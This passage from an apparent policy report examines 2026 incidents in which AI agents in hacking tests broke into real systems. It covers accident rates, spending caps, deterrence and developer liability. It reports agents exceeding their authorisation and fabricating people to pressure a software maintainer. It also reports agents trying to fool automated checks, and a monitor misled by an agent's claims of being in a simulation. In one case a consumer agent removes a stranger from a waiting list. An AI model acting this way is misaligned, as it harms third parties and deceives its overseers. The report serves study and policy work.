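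| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–28 July | AISI hacking test, Internet access on purpose | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs | None found |
| OpenClaw, running Claude Opus 4.6 | Reported in August | Consumer booking a gym class | 1 agent | A stranger lost a place on a waiting list |

Google and Meta had incidents in tests they ran with Irregular, and traced them to the same kind of misconfiguration. Two more incidents involved OpenAI's agents. In one, agents intruded into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the other, agents hijacked a German-language wiki and many other sites. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose the hijacking until Reuters made it public.

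### Mistake or choice?

In September Anthropic withdrew part of its July judgement that its cases were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model. The company had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. At first the cases had looked like clear examples of agents mistaking real systems for test targets.

Opus 4.7 still fits the original description fairly well. It was mistaken about whether it had permission to attack. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

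The Mythos 5 intrusion is harder to excuse. During the run, the model clearly labelled what it saw as a sign of the real Internet in only about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. With stronger evidence, the model acknowledged more often that its target might be real, but its actions hardly changed. It abandoned its plan only when a message explicitly stated that the system was live on the public Internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and the case seems to fall between mistaking a target and choosing to attack one.

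The agents in UK AISI's test probably chose to break the rules. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI says it can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Some agents had wrongly concluded from faulty instructions that they could not solve the task within the rules, much like the agents given impossible tasks at OpenAI. Others broke the rules even though they had everything they needed. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do with their Internet access.

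The gym agent broke the rules because doing so helped with the errand. It wasn't in a test, so it could not have mistaken the booking system for one.

None of these cases began with a person deliberately releasing something that then spread too far. The closest case is the software that Mythos 5 published in a public library of Python code. It was meant for a fictional company, but 15 systems elsewhere installed it, and as with a worm, each further installation took no extra work. The library's security systems removed it within an hour. Anthropic believes all 15 systems happened to belong to security companies that install new software to inspect it.

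### Who noticed

Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August. It discovered the others, the earliest of which dated from April, on 24 July. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. AISI's security team saw unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The gym user knew within minutes because the agent told him.

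The computing bill didn't alert anyone in any of these cases. Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, which was apparently not unusual enough to make anyone look. This is further evidence against the idea that somebody notices when an agent uses a lot of computing power on an attack.

Monitoring what agents write doesn't always work either. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 run, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's repeated claims to be in a simulation misled it too. With those written thoughts removed, the system flagged about half.

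### Counting the accidents

The rate of accidents depends on which runs we count. Anthropic's first review found six runs that attacked real organisations among 141,006, or one in 23,500. After finding a seventh among the runs that this review had missed, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no other case as serious. Seven in 481 million is one in 69 million. But most of those records showed no sign of Internet access, so they are weak evidence of what an agent would do with it. If we count only the 9.2 million records that a first scan flagged for signs of Internet access, the rate is one in 1.3 million. The highest of these rates is almost 3,000 times the lowest.

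The number of incidents is uncertain too. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* that the public can't know whether such incidents have happened 100 times this year. The companies decide what to look for and usually what to publish, and victims often don't notice, so the true number is probably higher than the published one. Nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

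AISI's results look far more alarming, with agents taking unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Nine of those ten runs used Mythos 5, which took such action in 21% of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3% of its 35 runs, and the other five models never did in the remaining 44. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had created. AISI says the 19 unsanctioned actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity, so the 122 runs provide less evidence than 122 independent runs would.

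In September AISI reported a separate experiment in which everything outside the task was simulated, including the victims. GPT-6 Astra carried out an unrequested attack on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order from AISI's experiment. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The two tests measured different things. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so Astra may have scored higher in AISI's experiment partly because it is better at hacking. The rate is not a fixed property of the model, since it varies this much with the design of the test.

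Neither of AISI's figures is a rate for ordinary use, in which most people ask agents to do something other than hacking, with the filters that normally block hacking switched on. AISI had asked the agents to hack something and had switched those filters off. The July task was also very hard, and faulty instructions sometimes made it look impossible.

Another problem with simulations is that some models might behave worse in them than they would towards real victims. In Anthropic's attempts to recreate its incidents, models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. However, Mythos 5 mistakenly reached the same conclusion while it was on the real Internet.

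We would need data from ordinary tasks to measure the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI has come closer to this with a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI also says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic office settings. That is encouraging, but we would need the rate itself to estimate the number of accidents.

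### How cost affects the number of accidents

An accident of a given size can happen only in a run with a large enough budget to cause it. So:

expected accidents = number of qualifying runs × accidents per qualifying run

Suppose that one kind of accidental break-in takes $1,000 worth of computing and happens in one of every 100,000 runs that could cause it. The table shows a year of runs before and after the price of that computing falls tenfold. All the numbers are invented.

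| Budget per run | Runs per year | Runs that qualify at $1,000 | Runs that qualify at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 million | 0 | 0 |
| $100 | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |
| $1,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| $10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Total** | | 51,000 | 1,051,000 |
| **Expected accidents** | | 0.5 | 10.5 |

The price falls tenfold, but the number of accidents rises about twentyfold because far more runs have small budgets. If accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year rises from 40% to near certainty.

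Cheaper runs may go wrong less often, because people with small budgets mostly ask for harmless things. But even if the $100 runs were one-tenth as likely to go wrong as the expensive ones, they would still cause one accident a year, twice as many as all the expensive runs combined. A safety team that watches only its most expensive runs could miss most accidents.

A tenfold fall in price is realistic, since prices fell even further within five months in the AISI comparison described earlier. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that successful hacking runs cost substantially less with Astra than with Sol, even if both models' tokens cost the same. The example assumes that people keep their dollar budgets the same and let agents do more work. If they cut their budgets as prices fell, the number of qualifying runs would not change. So far, they seem to use cheaper computing for longer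 runs, at least in hacking tests.

The rate per run can also change, and the evidence on this is more hopeful. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In coding tasks unrelated to hacking, Mythos 5 tried to escape its test environment in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The simulations actively provoked bad behaviour, so the differences between models are more informative than the percentages themselves. Anthropic thinks it was a mistake to omit from Mythos 5's training some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. If better training made accidents ten times rarer, the 10.5 in the example would fall to about one.

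Clear instructions may help and take almost no effort to add. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch just before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since the reminder. One sentence of instructions at the start of a 30-hour run is therefore unlikely to be enough.

### Spending caps and time limits

A spending cap reduces the number of qualifying runs. A $500 cap on every run would prevent the $1,000 accident in the example. Once the price fell to $100, the same cap would prevent none of the 10.5 accidents. A cap below $100 would prevent them but would also interrupt more than a million runs a year, nearly all of them harmless. A cap on tokens would be less affected by falling prices, but it would still lose effectiveness as models became able to do more with each token.

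Willison (2026) called in October for nearly everything to have a hard budget cap by default. Default caps would probably help most with forgotten agents and careless users. They would help less with hacking tests at AI companies, the runs most likely to go wrong, because the companies would raise the cap.

Time limits have similar effects. The Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions. The agent reached the Internet after about 30 actions but published its malicious software only after about 1,400, so a limit of 1,000 would have prevented the worst of the harm. Such a limit would not have stopped the gym agent, which needed only minutes, and faster agents will be able to do more within any limit measured in hours.

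In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 had no way to abort its task and went on to break into outside systems. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the session ended only when the model had used up its tokens. A smaller token budget might have stopped it sooner, and so might a way to abort the task, which would cost nothing to add.

Caps on single runs are also reliable only if agents work alone. In the example, none of the ten million $10 runs qualifies, but together they cost $100 million. If a hundred of those agents worked together, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, they could do $1,000 worth of work without any of them exceeding its budget. A company that relies on caps therefore has to limit what a group of agents can spend together, or keep the agents from communicating.

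### Could an ordinary user set one off?

Nearly all of these incidents happened in hacking tests with safeguards turned off. Someone using an agent to plan a holiday doesn't have the budget or the unrestricted model used in such tests, and doesn't ask the agent to break into anything. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its four incidents unlikely in ordinary use, and found that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth. Accidental attacks may therefore be a problem only for a handful of AI companies and testing institutes.

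An Australian man was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model act on its user's behalf, to try to get a place in a popular gym class. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes an ABC News report that the agent found, within minutes, a way to book classes several weeks further ahead than the gym allowed. The man was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked the agent whether it was possible to move him to the top. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and tested it by removing the person at the top of the list.

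He had asked a question, and the agent took the action he was asking about. When he then asked it to put the other person back, it replied that it couldn't, according to Information Age. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, used the case to warn people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to approve the agents' actions themselves.

Men's Fitness identifies the user as head of AI at a technology company, and he had been experimenting with OpenClaw, but his request took no expertise. The agent ran on Opus 4.6, a model anyone could use, and whatever safeguards were in place did not stop it. Filters that look for hacking may have little to detect when the user has an ordinary goal, such as going to the gym.

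So ordinary users can set off an unauthorised intrusion, but it is unclear whether they can set off a large one. In this case, a stranger lost a place in a queue. The attack on Hugging Face used an estimated $16,000 to $250,000 of computing, and very few people would let an agent spend that much on an errand. If prices fell a hundredfold, the same amount of computing would cost $160 to $2,500, which some people would spend. Their agents would still have the safeguards that OpenAI's test agents lacked, unless they ran an open-weight model without any.

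Budget is also a poor predictor of damage. The gym agent did little harm because the flaw it found exposed little. A few minutes of similar work on a system that many companies depend on could do much more harm without a larger budget. Such systems are usually better protected than a gym's booking page, and that protection is a better reason for confidence than the user's lack of money.

The number of intrusions also depends on how many people use agents. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), billions of agents could soon be acting for people. If agents carried out a billion tasks a year, and each had a one in ten million chance of ending in an intrusion (an invented rate), there would be 100 intrusions a year. Most would probably be as trivial as the one at the gym, and the victims might never learn why they lost their place.

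### Forecasts of a much larger accident

The 40% chance mentioned earlier, that an AI malfunction will cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage before 2032, comes from the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. It dates from October 2025, when only 41 people had made a forecast. The figure was 25% when the question had 36 forecasters, so a few people who join or change their minds can change it a lot. The 40% figure also predates every incident in this section.

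A larger and more recent survey suggests a lower risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from May and June 2026 for an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. If the risk were the same every year, the chance by the end of 2031 would be about 20–24%. That is roughly half of Metaculus's figure, even though the event could be much smaller than the one Metaculus asked about. The survey ended a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so its participants might give higher numbers now.

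Like the Metaculus question, the survey covered far more than cyberattacks. Damage of $200 billion would be twenty times that of NotPetya and more than GovAI's rough upper bound for a worm released today. A forecaster could expect accidental intrusions to become common and still think a disaster of this size would have some other cause.

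## Whom deterrence can reach: attackers, states and AI developers

The argument about accidents ended with the claim that the right threats or defences can deter anyone who would pay for a large cyberattack. Cheaper attacks make deterrence harder. The intrusions of 2026 add another difficulty, because nobody at the AI companies decided to attack anyone.

### The attacker's calculation

One condition covers both deterrence by punishment, such as prison, sanctions or retaliation, and deterrence by denial, which lowers the chance of success. A calculating attacker goes ahead if:

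G > C + qS

G is the expected gain, or the value of success multiplied by its probability. C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of getting caught and punished, and S is the penalty, measured by what the attacker would pay to avoid it. Better defences lower G, and better detective work raises q.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Expected gain (G) | Cost (C) | Expected penalty (qS) | C + qS | Attack? |
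|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100,000 | $80,000 | 3% × $1 million = $30,000 | $110,000 | No |
| AI cuts the cost by 90% | $100,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 | $38,000 | Yes |
| AI, but police catch 10% of attackers | $100,000 | $8,000 | $100,000 | $108,000 | No |
| AI, but defences stop two-thirds of successes | $33,000 | $8,000 | $30,000 | $38,000 | No |

Without AI, the cost of an attack provides most of the deterrence, so a weak threat of punishment is enough to provide the rest. Once AI has cut that cost, the expected penalty has to rise from $30,000 to at least $92,000 to have the same effect. The police would have to catch attackers about three times as often, or courts would have to punish them about three times as severely. Courts can increase punishments only so far, because some crimes already carry a life sentence.

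Making many attempts increases the risk of getting caught. In the campaign that Snorre Fagerland observed, an attempt cost about $4 in tokens and a success about $50. If each attempt had also carried a one in 25,000 chance of a $1 million penalty (both figures are invented), the expected penalty would have been $40 per attempt and $480 per success, nearly ten times the cost of the tokens. But if the hacker lives somewhere that will never arrest them, the expected penalty is close to zero, leaving only the $50 in tokens per success.

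AI can also raise or lower q. An AI provider may notice an attack that runs on its service, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but an attacker who uses AI may need fewer accomplices, which leaves fewer people who could reveal the attack.

### Criminals and lone hackers

The Conficker worm is probably the best example of the threat of prosecution deterring an attack. It gave a Ukrainian criminal group control of about 10 million machines, but the group never used them for a major attack. Halstead and Righetti cite the journalist Mark Bowden's account that the worm had become "too hot to use". It had drawn the attention of security researchers around the world, which made prosecution more likely. That attention also brought in defenders, so the group may also have doubted that an attack would succeed.

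Other criminal groups have shown similar caution. Halstead and Righetti know of none that released a worm designed to damage as many systems as possible, and the ransomware group BlackMatter explicitly avoided some sectors. A worm that spreads too far can hit victims in the country that shelters its makers, or bring foreign pressure on that country's government. Professional criminals also have an income they could lose, and quieter ways to earn it. With a worm, they would have to negotiate ransoms with thousands of small victims, so worms might be unattractive even without the threat of prison.

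Lone hackers seem harder to deter. In 1990 a court convicted Robert Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, and sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of about $10,000. Individuals still released between four and nine worms with destructive aims from 1998 to 2005, by Halstead and Righetti's count. Some wanted to show off or cause chaos, and it is hard to design a penalty that outweighs that kind of gain for everyone.

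The number of potential attackers matters too. Suppose AI gave 1,000 people who wanted to release a destructive worm the skill to do it, and the threat of prison deterred 99% of them. Ten would remain, and any one of them could release a worm. Denial has a better record against individuals, whose worms almost disappeared after email filters and automatic updates made them harder to write.

### States

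The United States responded to the worms of 2017 with criminal charges and sanctions. In 2018 prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry and the theft from Bangladesh's central bank. In 2020 they charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other attacks. Neither North Korea nor Russia hands over its hackers, so the accused mainly lost the ability to travel safely.

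North Korea kept stealing after the charges, taking $1.5 billion from Bybit in 2025. The country was already under heavy sanctions, so new ones added little to S. It has not released another worm on the scale of WannaCry, but this is weak evidence of deterrence, because targeted thefts earn far more and North Korea may not have had another exploit as good as EternalBlue.

Russia's apparent restraint since NotPetya is more informative, because its war in Ukraine has given it a motive to use destructive worms. Russia may fear another diplomatic backlash, but it may also prefer to save its best exploits for spying, which is safer because governments largely tolerate it, unlike destructive attacks.

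Russia also suffered from NotPetya itself. Unlike most penalties, such blowback can hurt an attacker even if nobody identifies it. North Korea is less exposed because few of its systems are on the Internet, but a worm could still hurt it by hitting China, which accounts for most of its trade.

An attack on American power or water supplies would risk a much larger penalty. In Axios' *The Big One*, General Paul Nakasone, former head of the NSA and US Cyber Command, said that states know the United States would respond to a direct attack and might not limit its response to cyberspace. If that response could include missiles, even a modest chance of being identified should deter most governments.

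This threat has not stopped states from preparing attacks. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have broken into American critical infrastructure. They have not used that access to cause a major outage. We would expect this if deterrence worked, but also if China had no reason to attack outside a war.

### When nobody chose the attack

Nakasone also said a state that had broken into the systems behind food or water supplies could lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage it did not want, a danger that the threat of retaliation does not remove. He was one of seven former senior officials and security experts Axios questioned in February 2026 about what a major AI-enabled cyberattack would look like. They tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack, partly because fear of retaliation discourages states from attacking deliberately.

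The seven people Axios surveyed did not all emphasise accidents. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, considered an attack of unprecedented scale certain and named Russia as a possible culprit. Axios gives no probabilities and does not say how many of the seven held the majority view, so the survey is a weak basis for a forecast. The reasoning behind the majority view is stronger. Deterrence prevents only deliberate attacks, so it raises the proportion that are accidental. If a country faced nine deliberate attacks and one accident in a decade, and threats prevented eight of the deliberate ones, one of the two remaining attacks would be an accident.

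Threats don't prevent accidents the way they deter attackers, because deterrence requires someone who weighs the gain against the risk. Nobody at OpenAI weighed the benefits of breaking into Hugging Face against the penalty. The agents did make choices, but there is no sign that they feared prosecution. Many of them did worry about the automated check they expected on their answers, but they responded by trying to fool it rather than by following the rules.

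People did choose to run the test, though, and they chose how closely to watch it. Threats can influence those choices.

### How liability can make developers careful

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rule for negligence in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident, and L is the loss it would cause. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

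Suppose, using invented numbers, that monitoring hacking tests for a year costs $500,000 and reduces the chance of a serious break-in from 10% to 2%. A break-in would cost the developer $5 million and outsiders $15 million. The monitoring reduces the expected loss by 8% × $20 million, or $1.6 million, so under Hand's rule the developer should pay for it.

A developer that ignores outsiders' losses will decide against monitoring, because its expected saving is only 8% × $5 million, or $400,000, which is less than the monitoring costs. If it expects a 50% chance of having to compensate the outsiders, its expected saving rises to $1 million and the monitoring becomes worthwhile. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore prevent an accident that nobody would have chosen to cause.

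The threat of liability works less well for rare disasters. A precaution that removes a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion loss is worth $1 million. But a company that would go bankrupt after losing $100 million can't lose more than that, so the same precaution is worth only $10,000 to its owners. For losses of this size, a government may have to require the precaution in advance or make companies buy insurance.

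P also depends on what the developer knows. OpenAI had three warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, so it would have had trouble defending a very low estimate of P in July.

### What the companies have faced

OpenAI suffered some of the consequences of the accident without any court's involvement, through its investigation and research delays. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026. For companies racing each other, a delay of a few weeks may hurt more than an ordinary fine.

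Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, reported in late July that Hugging Face's CEO, Clem Delangue, had asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and provide $100 million in computing for cyber defence across Hugging Face's community. OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not yet publicly agreed to either request. It later let outside researchers read some of the records. The $100 million is 400 times this report's highest estimate of the attack's computing cost, but it does not measure Hugging Face's losses.

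In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). In September members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*). The subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September. Chris Painter, METR's president, urged companies and the government to publish more about incidents, and several senators agreed. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

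The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can legally compel the release of documents. It opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. In October it sent subpoenas to the two AI companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the FTC reportedly plans to seek testimony from top executives.

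Private and state lawsuits also followed the breach. One asks a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls it meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance and wants it to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

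Bonta also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted each of the 700 agents as one violation, the total would be $1.75 million, less than the lowest estimate of what OpenAI's own investigation cost. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The orders to change practices and surrender profits would probably matter more than the penalties for the attack itself.

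In its suit, California claims that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which cites NBC News. If that is right, the public record covers about a third of the company's known incidents. Many may have been trivial, but OpenAI seems to have disclosed more to official investigators than in its voluntary reports.

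### Who is liable?

The law is clearest about the liability of the hacked company, which did least to cause the attack. Surnow explains that courts and regulators usually go after that company for failing to protect its customers' data, as they did with Equifax. This gives companies a reason to invest in security, which helps deterrence by denial, but it is unfair to a company that took reasonable care and was breached through someone else's faulty software. There is no firm precedent for making the software's maker pay, and SolarWinds was not held liable for the attack that spread through its updates. Whether AI providers are responsible for what their models do is also unsettled, and Anthropic faced no repercussions after its model was used in the 2025 espionage campaign.

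Hacking law offers little help with accidents. When Morris appealed, the court held that prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to get into other people's computers, not that he meant to do damage. That was enough to convict Morris, who wrote a worm, but OpenAI's staff did not intend the agents to get into Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at the Senate hearing, according to Zweifel-Keegan. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report in which Gabriel Weil, another law professor, warns that current law might leave nobody liable when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it.

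The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sees less of a gap. In The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable*, he compares agents to tools and says audit trails have shown them carrying out their instructions. That claim doesn't fit the Hugging Face records very well, since agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. But his case for developer liability may not depend on it, because a company can be responsible for an unsafe product even when the product does something the company never asked for.

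Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act to address this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes its provisions. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a stricter bill.

| Legal route | Who could be liable | What the accuser has to show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The person who meant to get in | Intentional access without permission | In force |
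| Hawley and Murphy's bill, operators | Whoever runs the agent | They knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage | Not passed as of 9 November |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill, developers | The agent's developer | They knew or should have known it could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Not passed as of 9 November |
| Trahan's bill | The agent's developer | The agent caused harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Draft, October |

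OpenAI would have trouble denying that it knew its agents could hack, because it was running a test to measure their hacking ability. The dispute would be over whether its safeguards were reasonable, and Hand's rule is one way to decide. A law that depends on knowledge could discourage companies from testing their models, but the words "should have known" reduce that danger.

Trahan's approach would also affect how many tests a company runs. In the example above, monitoring leaves a 2% chance of a break-in. Under a negligence rule, a developer that pays for the monitoring owes outsiders nothing if the break-in happens anyway. If it has to pay regardless of care, each additional year of testing adds 2% × $15 million, or $300,000, to its expected costs. That gives it a reason to drop tests that are not worth the risk, though some of them may be useful for safety.

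Companies can also use contracts to shift liability to someone else. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such terms can't bind a third party that never signed them, such as Hugging Face. But they can mean that the customer ultimately pays for the damage, even though the customer knows much less than the developer about what the model learned in training.

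The White House prefers voluntary promises and existing law. In September the leading AI developers accepted safety commitments that the White House called "morally binding" and Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed as unenforceable. Zweifel-Keegan partly disagrees with Blumenthal, because the FTC can act against companies that break their public commitments. According to Stanciuc, the administration's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to report incidents and repair the harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delays. Companies will take these instructions more seriously if they know the penalty for ignoring them.

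### Mistaking an accident for an attack

All these penalties depend on knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in until OpenAI worked it out, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach. Ticong points out that the victim of such an attack sees only what happens on its own systems, while the agents' operator has the fuller record, but OpenAI had not been looking at its record.

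The evidence that agents leave can also be ambiguous. In May 2026 someone attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, by uploading hundreds of packages. Dickinson Wright reports that independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained the letters "oai" and the code looked machine-written. OpenAI said it was investigating. The researchers may well be right, but anyone who wanted to frame OpenAI could have chosen the same names and used an AI to write the code.

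Such mistakes weaken deterrence as well as harming the innocent. Deterrence depends on how much attacking raises the chance of punishment, so a state that expects its rivals to blame it regardless has less reason to hold back. If a state expects punishment 30% of the time when it attacks and 10% when it does not, attacking raises its chance of punishment by only 20 percentage points.

A mistaken accusation between states could start a conflict. Suppose Nakasone's imagined agent shuts down a city's water supply. Investigators would correctly identify the foreign state's hackers inside the system, but they might wrongly conclude that someone had ordered the shutdown. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director, told Axios he worries about AI both carrying out attacks and detecting them, with people relying on its reports to decide how to respond.

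In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. If one country lost control of an agent, it could use the channel to admit this before the other retaliated, and the victim could use it to ask for an explanation. If the agent were still active, the two sides could also exchange the technical details needed to stop it.

But a government can report an accident only after discovering it. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and a confrontation over a blackout could become dangerous much sooner. The government would also have to learn about the incident from the company, so it is important that companies report to their own governments quickly. In Nakasone's scenario, admitting the accident would also mean admitting that the government had hackers in the other country's water system.

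The victim would also have to believe that the attack was an accident, which a deliberate attacker would have good reason to claim too. Records of the agent's instructions and reasoning would make the claim easier to check, though a state could forge them or withhold them to protect secrets. As a compromise, the victim could reduce the penalty, but not waive it, if the state reported the accident promptly, helped with repairs and paid compensation. That would encourage states to admit accidents while still penalizing any that falsely claimed one.

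### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, is a proposal for deterring states while they are still developing powerful AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* models it on the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, with methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. They would do so partly because a state in a hurry might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. Like liability, the threat of sabotage would therefore discourage risky choices that could lead to an accident.

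Cheap AI attacks make a rival's threat of sabotage more credible, because the rival is more likely to carry it out. Sabotage can also work as a form of denial, because it slows the project even if nobody knows who did it.

Deniability is a problem for the rest of the proposal, which calls for clearly communicated steps of escalation. A state can't respond to a warning it doesn't recognise. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems. A government that found similar damage in its most important AI project might have to decide whether a rival, a criminal or the project's own agents had caused it. It could ignore a real warning, or retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

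Cheap attacks would also let more countries and groups interfere, including some that don't care about keeping the peace between the major powers. On balance, cheap attacks seem to make sabotage easier but the standoff less stable. The measures that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, such as greater transparency about data centres, would help only if states could also tell sabotage from an accident.
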